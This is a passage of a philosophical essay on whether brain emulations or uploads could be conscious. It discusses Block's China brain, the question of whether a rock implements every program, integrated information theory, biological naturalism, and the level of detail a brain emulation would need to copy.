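In 1978 Ned Block published a different kind of counterexample, aimed at functionalism in general. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) describes Chalmers's version, in which the crowd with radios mentioned earlier is the whole population of China. If functionalism is true, the nation should have its own mind, with headaches that no citizen feels.

Block doubts that the nation would have experiences, meaning that there would be something it was like to be the nation. His argument allows that it could steer a robot body and hold a conversation, and do both well.

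The nation is in one respect a fairer test than the Chinese room. In the original room one man does all the work, and the symbols do nothing until he moves them. In the nation every neuron has a physical counterpart that acts directly on others, so a functionalist can't dismiss the case by saying that it lacks the relevant causes. Hilary Putnam, when he was a functionalist, couldn't have dismissed it as unforeseen either. Shores quotes him as saying that an electrical computer could have the same organisation as one made of cogs and wheels, or as human clerks with paper and pencil.

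Some objections to the example are practical. China has about 1.4 billion people, so each would have to stand in for some sixty neurons, and people react far more slowly than neurons do. Kanai and Ma think that many such bizarre systems fail to match a brain because too little happens in them in a given time, or because their internal connections are wrong. These objections aren't fundamental, since one can always imagine more people and allow them more time. The difference in speed would defend functionalism against the example only if experience required roughly the pace of a brain, and nobody has given a good reason to think it does.

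The better reply is that bizarreness is poor evidence. Chalmers points out that nobody has any idea how neurons could be conscious either. The replacement argument is also meant to show that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. But each of us knows from our own experience that a system of neurons can be conscious, and nobody knows anything comparable about nations. Block's example makes functionalism look strange and is a reason to want more than intuition in favour of the theory, but it doesn't refute functionalism.

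### Whether a rock runs every program

Arguments about what a program can do assume that there is a fact about which program an object is running. Searle doubted this in 1980, writing that his stomach runs any number of programs under some description, and that everything is a digital computer. Putnam went further in 1988, arguing that every ordinary physical object implements every finite program. This would be a serious problem for computationalism. If a rock runs the same program as an emulation of somebody's brain, then either the rock has that person's mind or running the program is not enough to have it.

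A switch with a button and two states, A and B, is enough to show how the argument works. Pressing the button changes the state, and otherwise the state stays the same. If the switch starts in A and someone presses the button, waits and then presses it again, the switch goes through the states A, B, B, A.

The atoms in a rock lying nearby are always moving, so the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. At the same four moments, it is in states r0, r1, r2 and r3. An observer can decide afterwards to count r0 and r3 as "A", and r1 and r2 as "B". Under this labelling the rock has also gone through A, B, B, A, and the observer could do the same for a program of any length.

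Chalmers's answer is that going through the right states once is not enough. To implement a program, a system must also be such that it *would* have gone through the right states if the inputs had been different. Suppose the person had pressed the button all three times. The rock would have warmed up just as before, so its labels would have stayed the same:

| Moment | Switch: press, wait, press | Switch: press, press, press | Rock, in either case |
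|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | A | r0, "A" |
| After step 1 | B | B | r1, "B" |
| After step 2 | B | A | r2, "B" |
| After step 3 | A | B | r3, "A" |

The switch responds correctly to all eight possible sequences of three inputs, but the rock's labels fit only the sequence the observer used to write them.

This rules out the rock, but not a giant lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs, since the table would have been right whatever the inputs had been. Kanai and Ma use a slightly bigger machine to show what the table lacks. It has two variables, *x* and *y*, and an input *u*, each of which is always 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, while *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and *u* was 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is *x*.

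If both variables start at 0 and the machine receives a single 1 followed by zeros, the pair (*x*, *y*) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 0), then (0, 1) again, and the output keeps alternating. But if someone forces *y* to 0 after the first step, both variables are at 0 and the output stays at 0 from then on. The lookup table matches the machine's normal behaviour, but nobody could make this change to it because it has no *y*. Chalmers's account of functional organisation, which lists a system's parts and how each depends on the others, excludes the table for the same reason.

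An emulation passes both tests. The computer's memory holds the current state of each modelled neuron, and changing a neuron's entry changes what later happens to the neurons connected to it. That seems a good enough answer to Putnam. If his argument had worked, it would have equally undermined the case that an emulation understands and the case that it has experiences, though the emulation would have behaved the same.

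A puzzle that Tim Maudlin raised in 1989 remains. What a system would have done with other inputs may depend on machinery that does nothing during the actual run. Why should idle machinery affect whether there is experience now? Kanai and Ma reply that only parts that help to produce the present state count, and that in their example the machine uses *y* at every step. The reply works less well for a real brain. A neuron might stay silent for a minute and not affect the others in that time, but most people would still count it as part of the brain's organisation.

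### Integrated information theory

Even if an emulation implements a brain's organisation, it does so in software. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), experience depends on the causal structure of the hardware. Unlike Searle, Tononi specifies which of the brain's causal powers produce a mind, and he provides a way to calculate the degree to which a system has them.

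The theory starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being informative and forming a single whole, and requires the physical system to have matching features. A system's present state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. The measure Φ (phi) is the amount of this influence of the system on itself that disappears when one splits the system into parts in the way that does the least damage. A heap of sand loses nothing, so its Φ is about zero. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two examples with six on-off units each. In the first, signals flow mostly in one direction, and Φ is 0.48. The second is full of feedback loops and has a Φ of 11,452. (The unit is the "ibit", which is peculiar to IIT and is not the computer scientist's bit.)

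*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to pairs of small systems in which one, a basic stored-program computer, simulates the other. In the example that Chandaria and colleagues describe, the target has four units joined in loops and a Φ of 391.25. The computer needs 117 units to simulate it and always gives the same outputs, but its Φ is below 6. Findlay and colleagues found that this result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. This would hold even for a flawless emulation of a human brain, which is why *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls IIT a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism.

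Under IIT, such an emulation would therefore lack experience, but its abilities would be unaffected. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that computers might in principle perform any function that conscious humans perform, while experiencing nothing or nothing like what we do. Applying the result for 117 units to a whole brain is an extrapolation, and Findlay and colleagues write only that a computer could "possibly" simulate our neurons without replicating our experience. The number of ways to split a system grows so quickly with its size that nobody can run IIT's calculation for a modern processor.

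Under IIT, an electronic brain whose physical parts acted on one another much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as a person, and engineers already build "neuromorphic" chips on roughly this principle. So if IIT is right, minds are literally substrate-independent, but unlike Koene's platform-independent code, they need hardware with the right physical structure. An upload could be stored on any disk but would be conscious only when running on such hardware. An emulation on an ordinary server would do the same work with little or no experience, and it could run on whatever hardware was cheapest.

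Chalmers asked on Twitter why ordinary computers could not be conscious on IIT, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) answers that causal power depends on the physical connections, regardless of what runs virtually on top of them. Kanai and Ma object that treating the hardware elements as the basic units is itself a choice made from outside. The natural units of a running emulation might be combinations of those elements. They also question IIT's exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious only at the level of description where it is most integrated. Without that postulate, an emulation could have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons regardless of what the transistors were doing. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have refuted exclusion, and Block might want to keep it, because it implies that the nation of China in his thought experiment is not conscious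 if each citizen is more integrated than the nation.

A more general complaint is that no experiment could show IIT to be right. The theory gives a Φ of exactly zero to any system without feedback loops. But one can "unfold" a system with loops by building a fresh copy of every unit for each step of time and letting each set of copies pass its results on to the next. An unfolded brain that worked in steps of a millisecond would need 3.6 million copies of every neuron to get through an hour, which is hopeless as engineering, but it would behave exactly as the original did. The unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues put forward in 2019, uses this as follows:

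1. Scientists test theories of consciousness by what their subjects report and do.
2. A system with loops and its unfolded counterpart report and do the same things.
3. According to IIT, one of them may be conscious and the other cannot be.
4. So no test of this kind could support what IIT claims about the difference.

*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) makes a closely related objection to the requirement of feedback. Supporters of IIT accept that systems can behave identically yet differ in experience, and *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the argument as still under debate. One possible defence is to test the theory on human beings, whose reports nobody seriously doubts, for instance by comparing waking with dreamless sleep. If the theory did well, one could then apply it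 to machines. This reasoning is respectable, but the human evidence would have to favour IIT over rival theories that fit the same evidence and allow emulations to be conscious. IIT also has some odd consequences, such as that a system stuck in one unchanging state, doing nothing, might be having an experience of "pure presence".

Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT about computers, but they also think the unfolding argument proves less than it seems to. In their two-variable machine, an experimenter can hold *y* at 0 for the whole run by clamping a single component. In the unfolded version, the experimenter would have to clamp a separate copy of *y* for each step. An experimenter could therefore tell the two systems apart by interfering with them, but this would not show whether the difference matters to experience.

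The unfolding argument is also a problem for functionalists who care about inner organisation, because they want to distinguish a person from a lookup table that behaves identically. The person's reports don't support that distinction any more than they support IIT's. Uploading a volunteer and asking the emulation whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the matter either, because an accurate emulation would give the volunteer's answers whether or not it felt anything.

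## Whether consciousness requires a living body

IIT ties experience to physical structure but gives life no special importance. Other philosophers and neuroscientists think experience depends on something that, as far as anyone knows, only living things have. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* calls one version of this view the biological requirement, the claim that having experiences requires having biological states. Saad doesn't defend the requirement but thinks it is especially crucial to whether AI systems could be conscious. It is just as crucial for emulations, because a computer has no biological states, however well it models a brain.

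The main defenders of views that tie consciousness to life disagree about which feature of life matters and which part of substrate independence to reject. Some deny that organisation is all that matters to a mind. Others accept that it is, but doubt that silicon could have the right organisation or that running a program is enough to have it.

### Prediction in the service of a body

Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the fullest recent case. Seth, a neuroscientist, uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. (Searle coined the name for a slightly different view.)

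The case starts from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals. It uses each guess to predict those signals, then compares the prediction with what arrives. It can reduce the error by revising the guess or by acting to make the signals match the prediction. On Seth's account, what a person consciously perceives is the brain's current best guess.

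The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to keep the body alive. These predictions can act as targets for the body to meet, as when blood pressure rises briefly to stop someone fainting as they stand up. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions are so unlike visual experiences. On his account, we see objects in space because visual predictions serve to find out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad because the predictions behind them serve to regulate the body. Both kinds of experience may rest on a formless feeling of being alive.

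Individual cells regulate themselves too. A 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggests that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a spike may be part of a cell's upkeep as well as a signal to other cells. Cells also continually rebuild their own material and the membranes around them, a process called autopoiesis. A computer doesn't make itself, just as a car factory makes cars but not itself.

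Seth connects the cells to perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things resist disorder. According to the theory, a system that keeps its prediction errors low also keeps itself in the states it needs to survive. Seth suggests that metabolism and perception may in some physical sense be the same process. But in metabolism, free energy is energy available to do work, while in the theory of perception it is roughly a measure of how badly a model fits its signals. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute what the equivalence between the two kinds of free energy means.

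Seth's main objection to substrate independence is to computationalism. A programmer can ignore what the transistors are doing because engineers designed computers to allow it. Brains evolved without any such design, so there may be no level of description at which one can ignore their finer details. This is partly an empirical question. Researchers have developed measures of how well one can predict a system's large-scale behaviour without knowing its small-scale states, and the results for brains could support his argument or count against it.

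The account explains a good deal about what human experience is like, but much less about which things are conscious. Even if emotions feel as they do because they help to regulate a body, a system without a body might have experiences that involve no emotion. Seth finds it easier to defend the claim that human experience makes sense only in light of our being alive than the claim that experience depends on living material. Only the second claim would rule out a conscious emulation.

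Seth also points out that every known conscious system is alive, which suggests that biological naturalism is no more speculative than its rival. But every known conscious system is also carbon-based, and Seth doesn't insist that consciousness requires carbon, so he needs a reason to generalise to life in particular. The features he lists might provide one, but in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on the article, Kleiner replies that most of them might not be unique to living systems. Seth himself says that his case isn't conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

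### Metabolism and brain waves

Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, also emphasises what goes on inside cells. Water molecules hit each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions, quite unlike an ordinary machine, whose parts push one another. Living things process information and also maintain themselves, whereas a computer processes a lot of information but has no metabolism.

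Godfrey-Smith allows that a machine can really learn and perceive, in a broad sense of those words, whereas Searle regards the computer's processing as fake. But Godfrey-Smith thinks the broad similarity between brains and computers hides large differences in detail. For example, a neuron's activity changes how it behaves later, an effect that engineers try to prevent in computers.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) adds large-scale electrical activity to his earlier account. He distinguishes the signals that pass between particular neurons from the slower, more diffuse rhythms that scalp electrodes record as brain waves. These rhythms come largely from ions moving across cell membranes too weakly to set off a spike. He conjectures that the combination of targeted signals and diffuse rhythms is crucial to felt experience.

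Some of his evidence comes from fruit flies. In 2003 van Swinderen and Greenspan moved a shape across a fly's field of view while recording from its brain. Brain activity at 20 to 30 cycles a second responded to the shape. Reward altered this response, and sleep-like states made it much weaker, but a slower wave showed neither effect.

In 2020, Grabowska and colleagues went further by showing flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, so they could tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. The researchers then associated the smaller object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. The flies became more likely to attend to the smaller object, and its flicker became synchronised with a faster rhythm in their own brain activity.

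These experiments link the rhythm to attention in flies, whose brains are very different from ours. They don't show that the rhythm causes attention, and attention is not the same as experience. Nobody knows whether flies have experiences at all. Godfrey-Smith also argues from what experience is like. At any moment, a person's sights, bodily sensations, mood and energy level form a single whole, and he thinks this is what one would expect if many different influences modulated the same large-scale activity. In *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024), he applies the theory to animals only distantly related to us. As a result, he sees more reason for moral caution about flies than about present-day computers, whatever programs they run.

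In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith disagrees with functionalists because he denies that a computer could do the same things as a brain. Like them, he doesn't believe that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they were conscious.

Godfrey-Smith also thinks it a mistake to talk of a perfect functional duplicate. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, that is a tiny functional difference. In Chalmers's replacement story, each new chip would therefore change the brain slightly, and the changes would accumulate. Chalmers appeals to the noise in biological systems, but this doesn't satisfy Godfrey-Smith, because a neuron's own activity keeps changing how it responds. Small differences can then compound in ways that comparing a chip with a neuron on a single response would miss.

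This is a good objection to the assumption that the organisation stays exactly the same, but it doesn't show that the differences would matter to experience. Caffeine and tiredness also change the details of how a brain works, and nobody thinks they put a person's consciousness in doubt. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his objection only reopens the question of whether biological details matter.

### Roles and the mechanisms that fill them

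Block is less sympathetic to functionalism. In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the physical mechanism that produces the pattern. Fragility, for example, is a role, because a fragile thing breaks when struck. Its realiser in a wine glass is the way the glass's molecules hold together, while a biscuit has a different realiser. Block thinks computational functionalists have been too quick to consider only roles, because the biological realisers might also matter to consciousness. He raised the question again in January 2026, in an interview on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape.

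One feature he has suggested is that nervous systems constantly alternate between electrical spikes and chemical signals at synapses. Godfrey-Smith offers a reason why complex brains might need to work this way, regardless of what produces experience. A brain that relied on spreading chemicals would be slow, and one with purely electrical connections would be fast but hard to rewire through learning. There may have been few other ways for complex brains to evolve, so the fact that conscious animals share this feature is weak evidence that it makes them conscious.

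Block's distinction shows that we need a further argument to get from "brains carry out certain computations" to "those computations are enough for consciousness". But it gives little reason to think that they are not enough.

### Energy

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, objects to substrate independence on the ground that its defenders ignore energy. In outline, the argument is:

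1. Any actual system needs energy to process information.
2. How a system gets and uses energy depends on its material.
3. So its information processing depends on its material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive. By "A depends on B" he means that changes in B cause important changes in A, so A might depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. He claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

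Even if one accepts the third step, the fourth doesn't follow, because substrate independence doesn't require every substrate to be equally fast or energy-efficient. Two machines could use very different amounts of energy to carry out the same process, just as an electric car and a petrol car can both drive from London to Leeds despite differing in range, cost and refuelling time.

Most of Thagard's evidence is about energy use and speed. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a conventional supercomputer can need thousands. An animal that took too long to recognise a predator would not survive. A neural network built out of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile, and use too much energy, to be useful. Facts like these limit which minds could evolve or be affordable to run, but they don't settle which minds are possible. An emulation that needed its own power station might be unable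 to compete with people and still be conscious. The evidence therefore has more to do with the forecast that competition will favour digital minds than with whether machines can have experiences.

The practical limits may also change. IBM's neuromorphic chip TrueNorth has a million artificial neurons and uses about 70 milliwatts. Thagard rightly takes such chips to show that material matters, but they also show that nonliving hardware can be far more energy-efficient than an ordinary computer.

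Thagard argues that the mechanisms that might produce consciousness all use a lot of energy, so they might depend on the particular kind of energy that brains use. He calls it "mere faith" to assume that uploading would preserve humanlike consciousness. But a process can need a lot of energy without needing it from a particular source, and he gives no evidence that energy from glucose contributes something to experience that electrical energy could not.

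Seth draws a related argument from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". A digital computer must constantly correct small errors so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine, and these corrections take energy. Brains are so efficient that they probably don't work this way, and if they compute at all, their computations may be inseparable from the tissue that carries them out. This is a reason to expect a digital copy of a brain to be inefficient and inexact, but not a reason to deny that the copy has experiences, unless experience depends on the brain's particular way of computing.

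### Adding the missing biology to the emulation

A defender of uploading can reply to all these views by adding the missing feature to the emulation. O'Connor, in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, introduces Seth's view with the point that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. The defender can accept this and simulate metabolism. The emulation could also have a simulated heart, lungs and blood supply to regulate, or control a robot body. This would take more measurement and computing, but the argument from computable physics applies to the rest of the body as much as to the brain.

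The reply works if the feature matters because of what it causes. Suppose fear depends partly on the brain's predictions about a racing heart. A model brain connected to a model heart could make the same predictions and the same errors, and these could affect its later behaviour in the same way. Mechanical hearts, which surgeons use as temporary replacements, offer some support for this. A patient can still be conscious without a living heart, presumably because what matters about the heart is that it pumps blood and sends the brain suitable signals.

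If experience requires metabolism itself, and not just what metabolism does, a model that includes every molecule still lacks experience. Seth uses the example of digestion, which by definition involves real food, so even a perfect model of it never digests a meal. Insisting that simulated metabolism is good enough begs the question, because it assumes that computation is enough for experience, which Seth denies.

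The features can be divided along these lines:

| Feature | Effects that a model could reproduce | What an ordinary computer would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of the body | Predictions that shape emotion and action | A body that has to keep itself alive |
| Self-maintenance of cells | Changes in when neurons spike | Parts that rebuild themselves |
| Brain waves | Coordination of neurons and attention | Rhythmic voltages across cell membranes |
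| Electrical and chemical signalling | Fast responses and lasting changes in synapses | Real chemical messengers |
| Energy from glucose | Limits on how much neurons can do | Chemical energy used inside cells |

Experiments can provide evidence about the middle column, for example by showing that a rhythm accompanies attention or that a spike protects a cell. But they can't easily show that a feature contributes something to experience over and above its effects, which is the same difficulty that the unfolding argument raises for IIT. The biological evidence therefore mostly supports the version of these views that a more detailed emulation could satisfy. There is little evidence for the version that would rule out every emulation, except that all the conscious beings we know of are alive. Functionalists are in a similar position, though, since no experiment has shown that the effects are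 sufficient for experience.

Godfrey-Smith doesn't fully agree with either side. He accepts that a system doing the same things as a brain would have the same experiences, but by "the same things" he means what physically goes on inside the system. A computer can model a brain wave by storing and updating voltages as numbers, without any such wave passing across the chip. Whether it is doing the same thing as the brain depends on whether one looks at the modelled voltages or at the transistors. Kanai and Ma disagree with supporters of IIT over which of these to look at.

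Different hardware might avoid the problem. Godfrey-Smith thinks that an artificial system with the right dynamics might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as an animal. Seth allows that the features which seem intrinsic to living matter may turn out to be finer-grained patterns of organisation, though he expects a conscious machine to be alive in some relevant sense. Both positions leave room for some artificial minds, but they make an emulation on an ordinary server a poor candidate for consciousness. If uploads needed hardware that maintained and rebuilt itself, they would also lose some of the advantages in premise 3, because growing or building a new body for each copy would presumably take much longer than copying a file to another server.

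Like IIT, biological naturalism is mainly an objection to the advice to upload, not to the forecast. Seth thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may count as intelligent, though he allows that some biological abilities might be impossible to simulate.

### What researchers believe

Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed 166 consciousness researchers at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. A majority believed that machines could be conscious. This counts against the idea that the field as a whole regards biology as essential, but "machines" could include artificial living systems, so some who agreed may still have thought that consciousness requires life.

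A 2024 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers, mostly not specialists in consciousness, to estimate the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median estimates were 25% within ten years and 70% by 2100. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2026) mistakenly presents these figures as the shares of researchers who expected AI consciousness by those dates. (An earlier draft gives 60% for 2100, the median answer from a separate sample of the American public.) A median of 70% means that at least half the researchers thought conscious AI more likely than not by 2100, but it doesn't show whether they had considered the biological objections or what hardware they had in mind.

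## What an emulation would have to copy

Premise 2 concerns whether anyone could build an accurate model of a brain, whereas the biological objections concern whether such a model would have experiences. Anyone who tried to build one would have to decide what to include. A brain contains neurons and synapses, but also supporting cells, hormones, many kinds of protein and ions in constant motion. Building an emulation is an enormous but imaginable engineering project if it needs only the connections between neurons and the strength of each one, but it will probably never happen if the emulation needs the position of every molecule.

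### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and a set of local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment as its neighbours act on it. Nobody has to program the abilities of the whole brain. Suppose the brain combines an object's colour and shape into one perception by making distant groups of neurons fire in step. If this rhythm arises from the way neurons work, a model with the right neurons and connections will produce it, even if the modellers don't know about it.

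But neurons have parts too, and so do those parts. The plan works only if modellers can stop at some level of detail, and the roadmap's main assumption, scale separation, is that they can. A system has scale separation when its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of what happens at a much smaller scale, so modellers can replace those details with averages or simple rules. For example, someone who emulates an old games console has to reproduce the 1s and 0s in its memory, but not the electric currents that carry them. A turbulent river lacks scale separation because its small eddies keep altering the large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies soon mispredicts the large ones.

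Nobody knows whether brains are more like the console or the river. Seth is doubting scale separation when he suspects that there may be no level at which one can ignore a brain's finer details. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that without a suitable scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They think the cut-off might come at the synapse, where a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals could replace its chemistry, or lower down, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. They consider it less likely that modellers could ignore single neurons and represent only groups of them. They cite Houweling and Brecht (2008), who found that stimulating one neuron could affect an animal's decision about what it had sensed.

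The roadmap also assumes that brain activity is computable, that scientists can understand the smallest parts they model, that a computer can run the result, and that modelling the brain and some of the body is enough. How demanding these assumptions are depends largely on where the cut-off is.

### Levels of detail and grades of success

Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a list of levels from John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 Oxford workshop. From level 4 down, each level includes everything in the one above it:

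| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in general, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
| 4 | Spikes, and synapses that change |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and ion concentrations |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
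| 8 | How proteins fit together into complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

The lower levels require more computing but less understanding, because scientists know far more about how molecules behave than about what a brain region computes. The first emulations might therefore be more detailed than later ones, since engineers would not yet know what they could leave out. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two hoped that less detail would suffice, and two thought levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

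The roadmap grades success separately from detail. The lowest grades, which are not yet emulations, are a list of all the brain's parts at a certain size, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. A "functional" emulation runs and produces the same general kind of activity as a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation does everything typical of its species, including learning, but does not reproduce a particular individual. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. People who knew the original animal should be able to recognise it in the emulation. Above these come the three achievements described earlier: filling a social role, having the original's kind of experiences, and being the same person.

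A species-generic human emulation could learn a job, so it might be enough to support the forecast that digital minds will prevail. But someone would have to train it, and it would lack the advantage Hanson sees in copying a worker who is already skilled. Koene's advice to upload requires at least an individual emulation. This is harder to build because researchers can study other people's brains to learn how a type of cell works, but not to recover one person's memories.

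Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must have to count as an emulation and not a simulation. They place models on seven scales, whose two ends look like this:

| Feature | Least realistic | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | A complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body's |
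| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Connections strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear |
| Model of each neuron | A simple unit without spikes | Many compartments |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals that alter how circuits respond) | None | Several systems that affect one another |
| Time resolution | No real measure of time | Microseconds or faster |

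Separate scales are more informative than a single list of levels, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a model could include every synapse in a brain and still be unable to learn. But the scales don't show how much each feature contributes to a brain's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a strictly empirical question and a central unresolved problem for the field.

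### Koene's black boxes

To work out what the parts do, Koene uses a method engineers call system identification. They treat a device as a black box, record what goes in and what comes out, and look for a function that turns one into the other. They must first choose which signals matter. In a computer's processor, the voltage pulses that represent 1s and 0s matter, but an emulator can ignore the heat the processor gives off. For the brain, Koene concentrates on spikes.

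The method is hopeless for a whole brain. Koene writes that one would probably have to observe the brain for its entire life, and would still miss abilities it never used. Smaller boxes are far easier to test. A box with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible input patterns, which an engineer running a thousand tests a second could try in about one second. With 100 inputs, the same job would take billions of times the age of the universe. But if a wiring diagram showed that the large box was made of ten separate boxes with ten inputs each, 10,240 tests would be enough. Koene wants structural data because the more one knows about how a brain is wired, the smaller the boxes one can divide it into.

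He lists four requirements for emulating a particular person's brain:

1. Choose the scope and resolution, which means deciding how big the boxes can be and which signals to predict.
2. Have a computer that can run the finished model.
3. Map the structure of that brain in enough detail to predict much of how each part will behave.
4. Record activity from the same brain at high resolution, so as to correct and tune the model.

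Koene thinks collecting the data is a bigger obstacle than computing. The fourth requirement is especially difficult because existing methods record either a few places in detail or a large area coarsely. He suggests putting large numbers of chips the size of red blood cells inside the living brain.

The function for each box only has to match its outputs, so a brain model built this way is an emulation made of simulated parts. This works if the inside of a box matters only through its recorded outputs, which is scale separation again. Small boxes can also have abilities that weren't used during the recording. For example, a neuron might respond quite differently in the presence of a hormone that was absent at the time.

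### How exact the numbers have to be

Some of the best evidence on what an emulation would have to copy comes from Eve Marder's decades of work on a small group of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Part of the group produces a steady three-phase rhythm. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Hundreds of thousands of them produced a rhythm very close to the real one, even though their settings differed widely.

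So a circuit can apparently tolerate a good deal of error in its settings, which should make a working emulation easier to build. But the settings are hard to infer from recorded activity, because many different answers fit. Researchers can't simply average the answers, because Marder and other colleagues showed in 2002 that the average of several working model neurons may itself fail to work. Her laboratory later heated the real circuit in different crabs and found that the rhythms were alike at ordinary temperatures but broke down in different ways when it got too hot. Two models that match under ordinary conditions may therefore behave differently under unusual ones, but an emulation of a particular person should react to a fever or a shock as that person would.

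The roadmap also gives some reason to hope that individual neurons can be simulated with less computation. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ion channels, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond of a neuron's activity. A simplified model that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003 takes 13 and reproduces at least as many of the firing features on his list. But these figures are for models that treat the neuron as a single point with no dendrites, and dendrites do more than add up incoming signals. Two signals that arrive together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same two on separate branches. Sandberg and Bostrom report that parts of a single neuron can act like small neural networks.

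In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated this makes a neuron. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, what a detailed model of a neuron from the cortex would do. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, one hidden layer was enough. The networks were compared with a model rather than a living cell, but the result suggests that point neurons are too simple for the human cortex. It also supports Koene's approach, since the networks predicted the model neuron's output without representing its ion channels.

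### What the worm's wiring leaves out

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. If a wiring diagram were enough to predict how a nervous system works, one would expect it to succeed for this worm.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured how signals pass between a worm's neurons. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, they stimulated one neuron in the head and recorded whether the others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, a signal passed reliably enough to meet their strict statistical test.

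They then used the wiring diagram to build a model and compared its predictions with the measurements. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more, but overall its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. They then adjusted the strength of each known connection, and whether it excited or inhibited its target, to fit the measurements as closely as possible. This improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

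Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that had trouble releasing such molecules, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses somewhat better. They found 53 pairs of neurons in which a signal passed in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. One neuron, RID, strongly affected three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should barely have responded. Some of these signals took less than a second, so an emulation couldn't treat them all as slow background changes.

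The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the altered strain crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less. The model's assumptions about timing may also have been wrong. Drifting molecules probably work best in a tiny animal, and Randi and colleagues note that they might be slower or weaker in a large brain, but human brains use them too. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 neuromodulators and thought an emulation would very likely need others not yet discovered, though they expected these to be fairly easy to add. They thought it only possible that an emulation would need the supporting cells called glia, which would increase the storage required at least tenfold.

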